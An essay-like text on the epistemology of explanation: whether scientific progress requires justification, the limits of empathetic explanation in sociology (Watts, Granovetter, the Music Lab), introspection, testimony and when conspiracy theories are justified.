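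Rowbottom (2008), in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress*, suggests that justification may only be a means to progress. In another argument, which he revisits in *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude*, he compares two equally advanced planets with the same true theories and similar technology, where only one planet's scientists have justification for their theories. He thinks unjustified changes of belief can still be progress. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who defends the view that progress means getting closer to the truth, objects that beliefs without any justification fall outside the scope of scientific progress.

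Rowbottom answers with a version of the case in which the scientists on both planets are justified, but those on one of them lack knowledge for Gettier's reasons. Niiniluoto's objection does not apply to this version, which is a bigger problem for Bird than the astrologers are for his opponents. Carnot had serious reasons for his conclusions, but he relied on caloric. Bird must either deny that Carnot knew his conclusions to be true, and so deny that he made progress in 1824, or accept that a scientist can know something through reasoning that depends on a false theory. The first option is hard to believe. The second is more plausible, but it needs an account of which false assumptions are harmless.

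Surveys of ordinary opinion don't settle the dispute. Moti Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter found that many people thought science could progress without justification, but also that there would be more progress with it. Rowbottom gives such answers no weight, because he thinks people without expert knowledge of science are no better placed to judge thought experiments about science than thought experiments in physics.

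### Three kinds of progress without justification

In *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, Dellsén tries to get beyond conflicting intuitions about astrologers by describing ordinary situations in science. He argues that if progress requires justified theories, much of what scientists do in these situations doesn't count as progress.

The first involves a field whose past theories about some phenomenon have all turned out to be badly wrong, and whose methods have not improved much since. Even good evidence for a new theory might not justify believing it, because similar evidence has misled the field before. If progress requires justification, nobody in the field can make progress by proposing a new theory, however accurate it is. Dellsén thinks it would follow that scientists who want to make progress should avoid the subjects that most need new ideas.

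His second kind of case concerns theories that unify earlier ones. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure (P), volume (V), amount (n) and temperature (T) of a gas, with R as a constant. It dates from 1834 and entails three older laws, including Robert Boyle's law of 1662 that pressure is inversely proportional to volume. A theory that entails several others can be wrong in more ways than any of them, so it is less probable. As with the two claims in a negligence case, each law can be probable enough on its own when the combination is not. If justification required a probability of 90%, two independent claims at 94% would each pass, but the probability that both were true would be only 88%. Dellsén's point is that bringing justified theories together under one law could fail to count as progress, although it looks like a clear example of it. He doesn't insist that the gas law itself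 was unjustified in 1834.

The third kind arises from disagreement. Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed a wave theory of light between 1815 and 1818, and it gradually replaced Newton's theory that light consists of particles. At some point in the 1820s, physicists with much the same evidence and training were probably split fairly evenly between the two theories. Many philosophers think such disagreement weakens each side's justification. If so, and if progress requires justification, progress on the nature of light stopped while opinion was divided and resumed once enough physicists agreed.

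A defender of Bird can answer the first case with Dellsén's own distinction between what constitutes progress and what promotes it. A bold theory in a field with a bad record might not be progress when someone first proposes it, but testing it could lead to knowledge later, so scientists who want progress would still have a reason to work on it. The gas law and the theory of light are harder for Bird, though the third case depends on a disputed view about disagreement. Bird could say that physicists knew some weaker claim at the time, such as that the gas law was accurate for the gases they had tested. Dellsén replies that this makes progress too easy to achieve, because a theory full of falsehoods would count as progress if it entailed a single new piece of knowledge.

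Dellsén concludes that justification is a means to progress and not part of it. He does not think this makes it less important, since without observation, data and argument, scientists would have to guess and would seldom find a correct theory. In another paper, *Scientific Progress*, he describes his view that science progresses when scientists become able to explain or predict more of the world correctly. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, counts as progress on this view even though it relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative. By contrast, if scientists learned that births outside hospitals around Berlin rise and fall with the number of storks, they would gain knowledge without understanding anything better.

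This would mean that a lucky explanation of a social event can be an advance if the person who holds it can use it to explain something. Ben can do this, and Ann could if she thought it through. That implication seems more acceptable for a community, which can go on to test the idea, than for an individual who just goes on believing it.

### What later confirmation does for the first believer

The four-colour theorem is a true mathematical claim whose first supposed proofs failed. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) lists the nineteenth-century proofs by Alfred Kempe and Peter Guthrie Tait as fatally flawed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken later proved the theorem in a different way. Their proof showed that Kempe and Tait's conclusion was true, but it did not repair the earlier proofs.

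Suppose, similarly, that researchers read the article about the school and carried out a genuine survey, which found that rents had driven the families out. Ben's original belief would turn out to have been true, but he would still not have known it when he first read the article, because a later discovery cannot change the reasons he had then. If he heard about the new survey and came to rely on it, he could know from then on why the school shrank. If he never heard of it, he would still not know, although other people would be much better placed to explain what happened.

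The invented survey would also have led to a real one. Rowbottom describes a comparable case in science. A leading scientist who lacks the money for an experiment claims to have done it and reports the results he would have got. His colleagues believe him, so they test the theory much sooner than they otherwise would have, and it passes. The lie promotes progress, but nobody has better grounds for the theory until the honest tests are done.

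In *Dejustifying Scientific Progress*, Dellsén and James Norton (not the Norton who wrote about Bradley) tentatively propose that progress on a question means increasing the justification for its true answer, whether or not anyone believes that answer. By that standard, the genuine survey is progress even if it changes nobody's mind. The invented survey is awkward for the proposal because, if it counts as evidence at all, it seems to strengthen the case for a true answer, and the town would then have made progress by being deceived.

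Confirming one belief is also little evidence that the method behind it is reliable. Suppose Ann has blamed landlords for forty misfortunes in the town, and they caused ten of them. If researchers confirmed one of those ten, she might feel vindicated, even though she had also blamed landlords for the thirty they didn't cause. Celebrated discoveries can mislead in the same way if people remember Dalton's atoms and forget that his formula for water was wrong. Anyone deciding whether to trust a person's next explanation needs to count the failures too.

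## Explaining people's actions by imagining their situation

People seldom keep count of how often their explanations are right. When they want to know why somebody did something, they usually imagine being in that person's place, and if the action then makes sense, they think they have explained it. Watts (2014) argues in *Common sense and sociological explanations* that professional sociologists do this too, far more often than they realise.

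### How the method works

Suppose Ella, another resident of the school's town, has heard that rents went up but has never spoken to any of the families who left. She might explain the shrinking school in four steps:

1. She pictures a family with two young children, a rented flat and a letter from the landlord.
2. She supplies beliefs and motives. The parents expect the rent to keep rising, and they want some money left over for the children.
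3. She asks herself what she would do in their place, and finds that she would move.
4. This is what the families did, so she accepts that they left because of the rent.

According to simulation theory, a view in the philosophy of mind, people understand one another by using their own minds as a model in this way. Alvin Goldman, who also developed reliabilism, defends the theory. The first three steps can also produce a prediction. If Ella wanted to know how a neighbour would react to a rent rise next year, she would imagine herself in the neighbour's situation and see what she felt like doing. Watts thinks people switch between predicting and explaining without noticing, and so assume that a story which makes sense of an action afterwards could also have predicted it.

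Social scientists use the same method to explain puzzling data. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used data to show that some American teachers altered their pupils' answers on standardised tests, a crime for which they could lose their jobs. To understand why, a researcher has to think about a teacher's incentives, her chances of getting caught and perhaps her low pay. Levitt has said that he always asks himself what he would do in the other person's situation, which physicists don't do when they explain how electrons behave.

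Watts uses the term "rationalizable action" for the idea behind all such explanations, that people's intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities explain what they do. He thinks many sociological theories are versions of this idea in technical language.

### Making sense of an action and finding its cause

The sociologist Max Weber made this kind of understanding, *Verstehen* in German, central to sociology. In *Economy and Society*, he defined sociology as a science that interprets social action and "thereby" explains its course and consequences causally. Watts complains that this definition doesn't settle whether the interpretation is itself the causal explanation or only part of one. Weber was clearer elsewhere in the book, where he warned that even the most convincing interpretation is only a plausible hypothesis until somebody checks it against events.

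Some scholars went further than Weber and held that nobody can explain human actions without empathy. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, replied that empathy is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining actions. A scientist may be able to explain and predict the behaviour of psychotic patients, or of people from a very different culture, without being able to imagine being them. People can also feel strong empathy for someone they have completely misjudged.

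They took their best example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If an enemy has bombed a town heavily for a long time, it is easy to understand why the townspeople's morale would collapse, and just as easy to understand why they would become defiant. Whichever happened, the explanation will feel right. By Bayes' rule, a feeling that true and false explanations produce equally often should not change anyone's confidence in the explanation.

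The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld made the same point in 1949, when he reviewed *The American Soldier*, a large survey study of American troops in the Second World War. He listed some statements as its findings, gave a reason to expect each one, and then revealed that the study had found the opposite. The table paraphrases three of the statements.

| Finding as Lazarsfeld first gave it | Why it seems obvious | What the surveys found |
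|---|---|---|
| Better-educated soldiers had more neurotic symptoms | Intellectuals are less stable than ordinary people | Less-educated soldiers had more |
| Soldiers from the country were in better spirits than soldiers from cities | They were used to hardship | Soldiers from cities were in better spirits |
| Soldiers were keener to go home during the fighting than after Germany surrendered | Nobody wants to be killed | They were keener after the surrender |

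Lazarsfeld remarked that readers would have found the real results obvious too, if he had given those first. This was a guess he did not test, but anyone can repeat the exercise. For instance, one could explain why soldiers were more eager to go home after the war in Europe ended by saying that they could no longer see a reason to be away.

Hempel and Oppenheim allowed explanations to cite motives. When cotton prices crashed in 1946, newspapers blamed a large speculator who had started selling because he feared he held too much, and smaller speculators who had panicked and copied him. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that this could be the beginning of an ordinary causal explanation, since what the speculator wanted and believed came before the sale. But they thought motives suggested only after the event are worth little unless there is some way to test whether the person had them, and a general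 law connects such motives with such actions. The demand for laws now looks too strict, because on Woodward's account a generalisation with exceptions can still explain, but the demand for a test is harder to dismiss.

### Whether reasons are causes

Ella could be right about what the parents were thinking and still be wrong about why they left. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers denied that reasons could cause actions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. One of their arguments was that causal claims depend on laws learned from repeated observation, but people usually know why somebody acted without knowing any such law.

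The American philosopher Donald Davidson rejected this conclusion in 1963. As he explains in the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he accepted that explaining an action by its reasons does not essentially involve laws, but held that the reasons are still causes. In Davidson's view, the main reason for an action combines an attitude, such as wanting something, with a belief that the action will help bring it about. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will turn on the lamp.

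Davidson's main argument starts from people who have more than one reason for what they do. Suppose a couple moved after a steep rent increase, and they also disliked their children's head teacher. Either reason would make sense of their move, but perhaps they moved only because of the rent. Davidson answers that the reason they acted on is the one that caused them to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers still think we explain an action by showing how it made sense to the person who did it. These philosophers need another way to say why the couple's dislike of the head teacher doesn't explain their move.

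Watts presents Davidson as having assumed that the reasons people give for their actions are self-evidently the causes, and thinks sociologists assume the same. The case of the couple with two reasons counts against this assumption. If both reasons make equal sense but only one was the cause, we can't tell which one it was from how much sense they make. So someone can agree with Davidson that reasons are causes and also agree with Watts that a plausible reason may not be the cause.

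### Details that the imagination fills in

Watts describes three problems with treating such stories as causal explanations. He calls the first the frame problem. When people imagine a situation, they fill in the details from memories, stereotypes and images so quickly that they don't notice. Ella never decided that the family in her mind had no garden, or that the grandparents lived elsewhere, but she had to picture the family in some specific way.

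Small details can affect what people do. In experiments that Watts cites, people asked to write down their favourite sports drink were more likely to name Gatorade if they had a green pen, and wine shoppers bought more German wine when German music was playing. Someone imagining shopping for wine probably wouldn't think of the music. Experiments like these tend to vary one detail at a time, so they can't show what a person would do in a real shop, where many such influences combine.

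Watts doubts that anyone could list the details that matter in a situation. To decide what matters, a person has to compare the situation with similar ones, but they can't tell which situations are similar without already knowing which features matter. Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into this circularity when they tried to write explicit rules for relevance. Watts says they had more success when they instead built statistical models from data.

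The frame problem may not undermine Ella's explanation, because a large rent rise probably matters to a tenant whatever music is playing. The problem is more serious when the supposed cause is weak or when the person imagining knows little about how the people concerned live.

### Crowds and hit songs

The second problem is that a group's behaviour may not reflect what its members are like, even if somebody understands each of them perfectly. Watts calls this the indeterminacy problem. His main example comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, which Granovetter called their threshold. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99.

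The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter thought newspapers would report the first case as a crowd of radicals rioting, and the second as a demented troublemaker breaking a window in front of solid citizens.

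He gave a general rule for working out the result. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next moment is F(r), the share whose thresholds the riot has already reached. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. A small change can matter even when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread, is 12, the rule gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, practically the whole crowd riots.

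Granovetter concluded that knowing people's motives is usually necessary but not enough to explain what a group does, because one also has to know how their choices affect one another. He applied the idea to strikes, voting and migration as well as riots. Some families at the school might have left only once enough of their children's friends had gone. If so, one town could have ended up with a full school and another with a nearly empty one, even if the rents were the same and the parents similar. Carla could still learn from her conversations why each family left, but not why so many did.

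In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested a related idea in an experiment now known as the Music Lab, which they reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Its 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

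The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices more noticeable. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and the hits varied from world to world. Both the inequality and the variation were greater in the second version. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later mentioned a song called "Lockdown", which came 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

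Someone who had seen only the world where "Lockdown" came first could easily have explained its success by its tune or lyrics, and might have felt they understood its fans. But the tune and lyrics were the same in the world where it came 40th. In real life, people see only one world, so they can't make this comparison. Salganik and colleagues noted that their experiment differed from real markets, which have advertising, critics and far more songs, but they expected other people's choices to matter even more there.

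### Events that look different later

Watts's third problem, the outcome problem, is that people often decide what counts as the outcome only after later events. A researcher whose first-choice journal rejects a paper may later see the rejection as the start of a better paper. Watts borrows another version of the point from the philosopher Arthur Danto. A historian may write that somebody invented the World Wide Web by inventing HTML, the language in which people write web pages. Nobody could have described the event that way at the time, because the Web became important only after other people had built browsers, search engines and shops.

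The school's decline could look different in ten years. If the school merged with a neighbouring one and flourished, residents might describe the loss of pupils as the first stage of a successful merger and look for people who had intended it. This problem seems less serious than the other two because careful wording can avoid much of it. For example, the reason the school had fewer pupils this September than five years earlier will be the same whatever happens afterwards.

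### Testing a story by prediction

Watts concludes that sociologists should judge explanations by whether they lead to correct predictions. They would form an explanation from some cases, use it to predict what happened in a similar case they hadn't used, and then check the prediction. The new case can be in the past. The prediction can be probabilistic or about a general pattern, as when the Music Lab researchers predicted that stronger social influence would make hits harder to foresee, without predicting which songs would be hits. Watts thinks that a causal explanation has to pass this test, but that passing it isn't enough to show causation, since barometer readings can be used to predict storms but don't cause them.

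He warns that tested explanations will often be less satisfying. Jennie Brand and Yu Xie studied how much attending college raised people's later earnings, and found that the people least likely to go gained the most. They checked this in two sets of data, which made the finding more trustworthy but also weaker. The pattern was strong for men and close to zero for women in the national data, but strong for women and close to zero for men in the Wisconsin data.

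Watts thinks the only honest conclusion about a unique event may sometimes be that no answer is possible. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, many commentators drew lessons about how to run companies. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell noticed that when critics asked whether these explanations applied to other companies, the commentators' defenders said they were only about Enron. The commentators had imagined that Enron would have survived without the supposed cause, and nobody could check whether they were right.

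This criticism of those explanations is fair, but it doesn't show that nobody can explain a single event. An explanation of one event usually implies other facts about the same event. If rents emptied the school, the children who left should mostly have come from rented homes, and the children of homeowners should mostly have stayed. Ella did not use these facts to form her explanation, so looking them up is a test of the kind Watts wants. Courts explain single events in much the same way, by checking whether a story fits evidence its author didn't have in mind.

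### Why the method works in daily life

Watts does not think people should stop imagining one another's situations. He says that without this ability only the simplest forms of social life would be possible. It works well in everyday life because people mostly use it on familiar people in familiar situations, where mistakes do little harm or are soon noticed.

The philosopher Robert Gordon describes a waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant who greets him in a Slavic language. The waiter might have mistaken him for a regular customer from the same country, or might be a spy looking for a contact. Gordon answers in English, and the waiter admits to having mistaken him for someone else. That settles the question within seconds, whereas a mistaken explanation of a riot takes longer to correct.

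Success in everyday prediction is imperfect evidence that people explain each other correctly. People tend to explain others' behaviour by their character when the situation is the real cause, but people also often choose situations that suit their character. For example, a man who finds company difficult may take a job in which he rarely has to talk. His colleague puts his silence down to shyness and correctly predicts that he will be silent tomorrow, but the explanation is at least partly wrong, because the job would keep almost anyone silent.

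### Whether understanding people helps researchers

In *Verstehen for Sociology*, a comment on Watts's article, Turco and Zuckerman (2017) agree with him that understanding an action doesn't guarantee a correct causal explanation, but they argue that it can improve one. They add that Watts has not shown that explanations without empathy avoid the frame and outcome problems. They also think that overfitting, in which an explanation matches accidental features of the data it was based on, may be a greater danger without empathy. A formula that nobody can make sense of only has to fit the data, whereas a story about people must also describe what reasonable people might have done.

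Their best example is a series of experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues. Since the late 1960s, psychologists had found that people favour members of their own group even when the group is meaningless, such as people who supposedly prefer Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's. The usual explanation was that merely belonging to a group makes people favour it. Yamagishi's team considered how the experiment must seem to the participants, who know almost nothing about one another except who is in which group. They can reasonably guess that everyone will expect members of a group to help each other, and may worry about their reputation if they don't help their own.

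If this is right, the favouritism should disappear when people know their own group but the members don't all know who belongs to it. The researchers tested this prediction, and the favouritism did disappear. They had reached the prediction by imagining the participants' situation, and it did not follow from the usual view.

Turco and Zuckerman also defend ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people they study. Harel Shapira camped with the Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the American border with Mexico between 2005 and 2008. The men talked about immigration and terrorism, but they rarely saw a migrant and had mixed feelings about those who came to work. Most were veterans, and Shapira concluded that the patrols, with their uniforms, ranks and code names, let them feel like soldiers again. Turco and Zuckerman predict from this that movements will recruit veterans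 more successfully if taking part resembles military life. The prediction is plausible, but they report no test of it, so it doesn't yet support Shapira's account.

Turco and Zuckerman also criticise Watts's own research. In the Music Lab, hits stayed popular because participants were anonymous and had no reason to stand out. In real life, people drop songs and clothes that everyone else has adopted, so fashions change. Turco and Zuckerman think the researchers might have anticipated this if they had considered what it is like to choose music among friends.

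Watts answered that they had misunderstood him. He objected to using empathy to decide whether an explanation is correct, not to using it to find explanations, and said that his own models had begun with it. His example was the success of the Beatles. A historian can explain it by the band's early years in Liverpool, the many teenagers with money to spend and America's need for cheering up after President Kennedy's assassination. We would learn little about it from a statistical model. The historian's account is far more satisfying, but only because we can easily imagine the band failing without these things.

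Watts also used one of Turco and Zuckerman's examples against them. They had said that imagining people's situations shows when to use Granovetter's model and when to use one in which people lose interest in whatever becomes too popular. In their view, the first fits contributions to a public good and the second fits fashion. Watts replied that mathematical analysis shows both kinds of behaviour can arise in either setting, depending on details that researchers would have to measure.

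After this clarification the two sides are close, and Yamagishi's work is consistent with both. Empathy suggested the explanation, and the results of an experiment that could have contradicted it supported it. This illustrates the old distinction between how somebody comes to think of a claim and what justifies it. Watts notes in the slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science* that people judge causal explanations by accuracy and interpretations by plausibility, and that neither quality guarantees the other.

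### Whether people know their own reasons

Carla didn't have to imagine why the families left, because she asked them. Their answers are better evidence than imagining only if people know their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on this in a 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

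In other studies, participants' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had only heard the situation described. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by asking what usually causes such behaviour. They thought people are often right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but even then don't observe the cause in their own minds. A parent who correctly blames the rent may therefore be applying the same common-sense theory as Ella.

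That would not make the parent's belief lucky. Common-sense theories about money may be reliable, and the parent has facts that Ella lacks, such as how much was left in the bank each month and what the couple said to each other the night they decided to move. The stockings are also an unusual case, because there was no real difference between them and few people would suspect that position affected the shoppers' choices.

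Mitchell and Tetlock (2025), in *Psychological elitism*, question the experts instead. They discuss psychologists who claim to know the unconscious causes of other people's judgements and treat the reasons people give as stories they tell themselves. They see several grounds for doubt:

- Experiments rarely settle which of several rival theories about a mental cause is right.
- Researchers have found it very hard to separate conscious from unconscious influences by indirect methods.
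- Some experts decide what is in people's best interests by their own values, then call people irrational for choosing otherwise.
- Experts disagree about the facts. Those who study unconscious bias, for example, dispute what its best-known test measures.
- A paper can appear in a leading journal after an editor and two reviewers have approved it, so other experts may not catch its mistakes.

They recommend starting from "epistemic parity", which means giving the expert's explanation and the person's own equal consideration until evidence favours one of them. Experts who think hidden motives distort everyone's reasoning have to show that such motives don't distort their own.

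This is a good reason not to dismiss what the parents told Carla merely because psychologists distrust introspection. It does not undermine the stockings study, since Nisbett and Wilson compared what shoppers chose with what they said, and didn't have to guess their motives. Similarly, if Dev's figures showed that families left at the same rate whether or not their rents had risen, that would count against the parents' accounts, however sincere they were.

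Carla should perhaps worry more about parents being tactful than about their unconscious motives. A parent who disliked the head teacher might well blame the rent when talking to the school secretary. If one parent in five did this, Carla would still be right about most families, but she would overestimate how many had left because of the rent.

### When an imagined explanation is well founded

Whether imagining people's situations is a reliable method depends on how broadly we describe it. "Imagining why people act" covers both a mother who works out why her son is quiet at supper and a columnist who explains a revolution abroad. The mother has seen her son in that mood many times and often learns the next day whether she was right, while the columnist may never find out. If we judge these as separate methods, the mother's is probably reliable, but Watts gives good reasons to doubt the columnist's.

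Most explanations of social events fall somewhere between these two. They are more likely to be true if the person giving them knows the sort of people involved, the supposed cause is strong enough to outweigh details nobody thought of, and the people acted more or less independently. Ella meets the first two conditions fairly well if she has rented a flat in the town herself. She can't tell whether the third holds, because she doesn't know whether families left to follow their friends.

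For an imagined explanation to be sensitive, something in the method has to change when the explanation is false. The feeling that a story makes sense usually doesn't change, as the bombed town shows. If births had fallen sharply and rents had risen, but the higher rents had driven out only a few families, Ella would have pictured the same letter from the landlord and reached the same conclusion. She is protected only against mistakes that would have changed the facts she started from. If rents had stayed level, for example, she would have had no letter to imagine, provided she heard about the rents from someone who would have noticed.

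She could improve on this without becoming a researcher. She could imagine why the families might have stayed in spite of the rent, and if that seemed just as natural, trust her first story less. Then she could look for a fact that would differ depending on which story was true, such as whether the children of homeowners had also left. A teacher could quickly tell her this. If the answer could have changed her mind and didn't, her belief would be based on more than her ability to imagine it.

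## Explanations taken on trust, and conspiracy theories that prove true

If Ella asks a teacher whether the homeowners' children have left, she has to take the teacher's word for it. She also learned from other people that rents had gone up. Most people get whole explanations of social events this way, from newspapers, colleagues or relatives, and never see the evidence behind them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything learned from what others say or write.

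### When someone's word is enough

Suppose Carla tells Ella why the families left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Locke and Hume seem to have thought that testimony is never enough by itself, so Ella would also need independent evidence that Carla is reliable. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in what people say to ordinary evidence. Ella may well have such evidence. Carla has told her things about the school before that turned out to be true, and a school secretary is in a good position to hear from parents.

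Anti-reductionists hold that a person may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to. Ella would then need no evidence that Carla had been accurate before, but she would lose her justification if she found out that Carla was campaigning for rent control and had exaggerated in the past.

The main argument against reductionism is that it seems to leave people knowing very little. Few people have checked whether most of their sources are reliable, and checking often means relying on someone else's word. Lackey's visitor to Chicago, for example, knows nothing about the passer-by who gives him directions. The main argument against anti-reductionism is that it seems to permit gullibility, since a skilful liar gives the listener no reason for doubt.

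A reductionist can soften the demand by asking only for evidence about kinds of speaker and kinds of subject. Most adults have found that strangers usually give honest directions and that school secretaries know what goes on in their schools. The two accounts then agree about most everyday explanations, but they still disagree about cases such as an anonymous online post by someone whose motives and access to the facts are entirely unknown.

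Neither account explains when testimony gives knowledge. Ben's belief is justified on both accounts because his newspaper is normally accurate, but he still lacks knowledge because the survey was invented. The philosopher Michael Welbourne thinks that speakers pass on knowledge itself. That would explain why Ben gets none, since nobody who worked on the article had any.

### Scientists depend on trust too

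In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that scientists, like people in everyday matters, often have to rely on trust because they can't check things for themselves. An experiment in particle physics may need one group to build part of the apparatus, another to make the measurements and another to do the calculations. Each has skills the others lack, so none can judge the others' work, and no single person fully understands the evidence for the result.

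Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either the whole team knows the result although no member does, or a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he was comfortable with neither, because group knowledge suggested some sort of superorganism and vicarious knowledge seemed too far from the ordinary idea of knowing.

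Accepting vicarious knowledge seems less objectionable than rejecting it. If it is impossible, the physicists don't know their own results, and hardly anybody knows that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. The American philosopher Brian Keeley uses the last two examples in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) to argue that there must be some procedure by which the people who make observations can pass their justification on to everyone else. In science, he thinks, this procedure consists of publication, peer review, professional reputation and the accreditation of universities.

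If a physicist can know a result by trusting colleagues, Ella can know that rents emptied the school by trusting Dev, even though she couldn't compare districts herself. She doesn't need to use the scientific method, but someone must, and her belief has to depend on that person's work in the right way.

The procedure sometimes fails. Scientists repeat only some experiments and accept many results on trust. The philosopher David Hull thought that fear of losing their reputations keeps scientists honest, but this works only if someone is likely to catch them cheating. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield claimed to have found a link between a childhood vaccine and autism, and others took 12 years to debunk the claim.

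### Suspecting Watergate

Trust is hardest to assess when the people offering an explanation may be hiding the real one. Keeley defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by the actions of a fairly small group working in secret. By this definition, some conspiracy theories are true. In June 1972 police caught five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington. UC Davis' *How Did the Watergate Scandal Popularize Conspiracy Theories?* explains that the break-in was part of a spying operation headed by officials from President Nixon's re-election campaign. Nixon did not help plan it, but he conspired to cover it up.

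Imagine two people who believed in the cover-up that summer. Frank believed in it as soon as he heard about the burglary, because he thinks the government is hiding something behind every event in the news. Grace, a reporter, suspected it and started asking who had paid the burglars. She came to believe it only after several people with no reason to protect one another told her the same thing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 scandals break during their lifetimes and the government covers something up in ten of them. Frank believes there was a cover-up in all 100, so he is right 10% of the time. Grace finds enough evidence to convince her in six of the ten real cases and is misled in one of the other 90. When she believes there was a cover-up, she is right six times out of seven, or 86%. Frank never misses a cover-up, whereas Grace misses four. But we learn nothing from Frank's suspicions,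 because he suspects a cover-up every time.

Frank's belief about Watergate is insensitive too, so he didn't know about the cover-up. If the burglars had been working for themselves, he would still have blamed the White House, while Grace would probably have found that the money came from somewhere else.

Frank could reply that he had some evidence, since governments have conspired before. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, Pigden, a philosopher who thinks it is often reasonable to believe in conspiracies, mentions the Kennedy administration's plot to overthrow President Diem of South Vietnam. In June 1972, such a history made it reasonable for a careful person to suspect a cover-up and look into it, but it wasn't enough to justify believing in one. Like the Blue Bus Company's share of the town's buses, the history would have been the same whoever was behind this burglary.

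The Watergate theory may have looked no better early on than many false ones. Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories* (2024) describes Steve Clarke's argument that it began as mere speculation, as did the now accepted theory that white settlers disguised as Native Americans led the massacre of more than 100 people at Mountain Meadows, Utah, in 1857. Clarke finds that early versions of the Mountain Meadows theory had no special merits compared with similar theories that were dismissed.

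Grace's knowledge did not come from science, because nobody else could repeat her interviews and she had no established procedure for finding out what powerful people were hiding. Dentith and Keeley suggest in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories* that any knowledge we have of conspiracy theories is largely "improvised".

Frank might still gain something from his way of thinking. Buzaglo (2025), in *Toxic Conspiracy Theories as Epistemically Illuminating Falsehoods*, discusses theories that change a person's whole picture of politics as well as their view of one event. He argues that if some theory of this kind is true, believing a false one can be remarkably illuminating. Someone who wrongly blamed the White House for a different burglary in 1972, for instance, would have been right that its officials were breaking the law and lying about it. But this benefit depends on luck,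 because Frank would have formed the same picture if the government had been honest, and it would then have misled him about nearly everything.

### Distrust that has to keep growing

Keeley wants to explain why people ought not to believe certain conspiracy theories, though he thinks no list of features separates these from the justified ones. Watergate, for example, has every feature he finds typical of unjustified theories, including an official story to overturn, a sinister purpose and a well-guarded secret. He isn't asking which theories are true, and he emphasises that people shouldn't necessarily believe everything that is true, because their evidence may not support it.

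Keeley thinks conspiracy theories appeal to people because they explain more than their rivals. They account for what the official story explains and also for "errant data", the facts that it leaves out or that contradict it. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, early reports said that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had received a warning, and none of them was in the building when the bomb went off. A theory that the bureau knew about the plot and bungled its response explains these facts too. Keeley answers that even the best theory shouldn't fit all the data, because some of the data are always false.

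Keeley thinks critics are too quick to complain, as they often do, that nothing could refute a conspiracy theory because its believers treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Nixon tried to mislead investigators, whereas neutrinos, though hard to detect, don't try to avoid detection. Anyone who had insisted on a theory that was easy to refute might have given up on Watergate too soon.

Keeley thinks the main problem with such a theory is that it has to keep adding conspirators. If the firearms bureau was covering up what it knew about Oklahoma City, the FBI should have found out when it investigated. It reported nothing of the kind, so the believer has to add the FBI to the plot, and then the journalists who must have come across the truth and kept quiet. Each addition makes the theory less believable and removes another source that the believer relies on for everything else. Keeley's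 extreme example is Holocaust denial, since anyone who thinks that so many witnesses and institutions could lie about six million deaths has no good reason to trust them about the rest of history.

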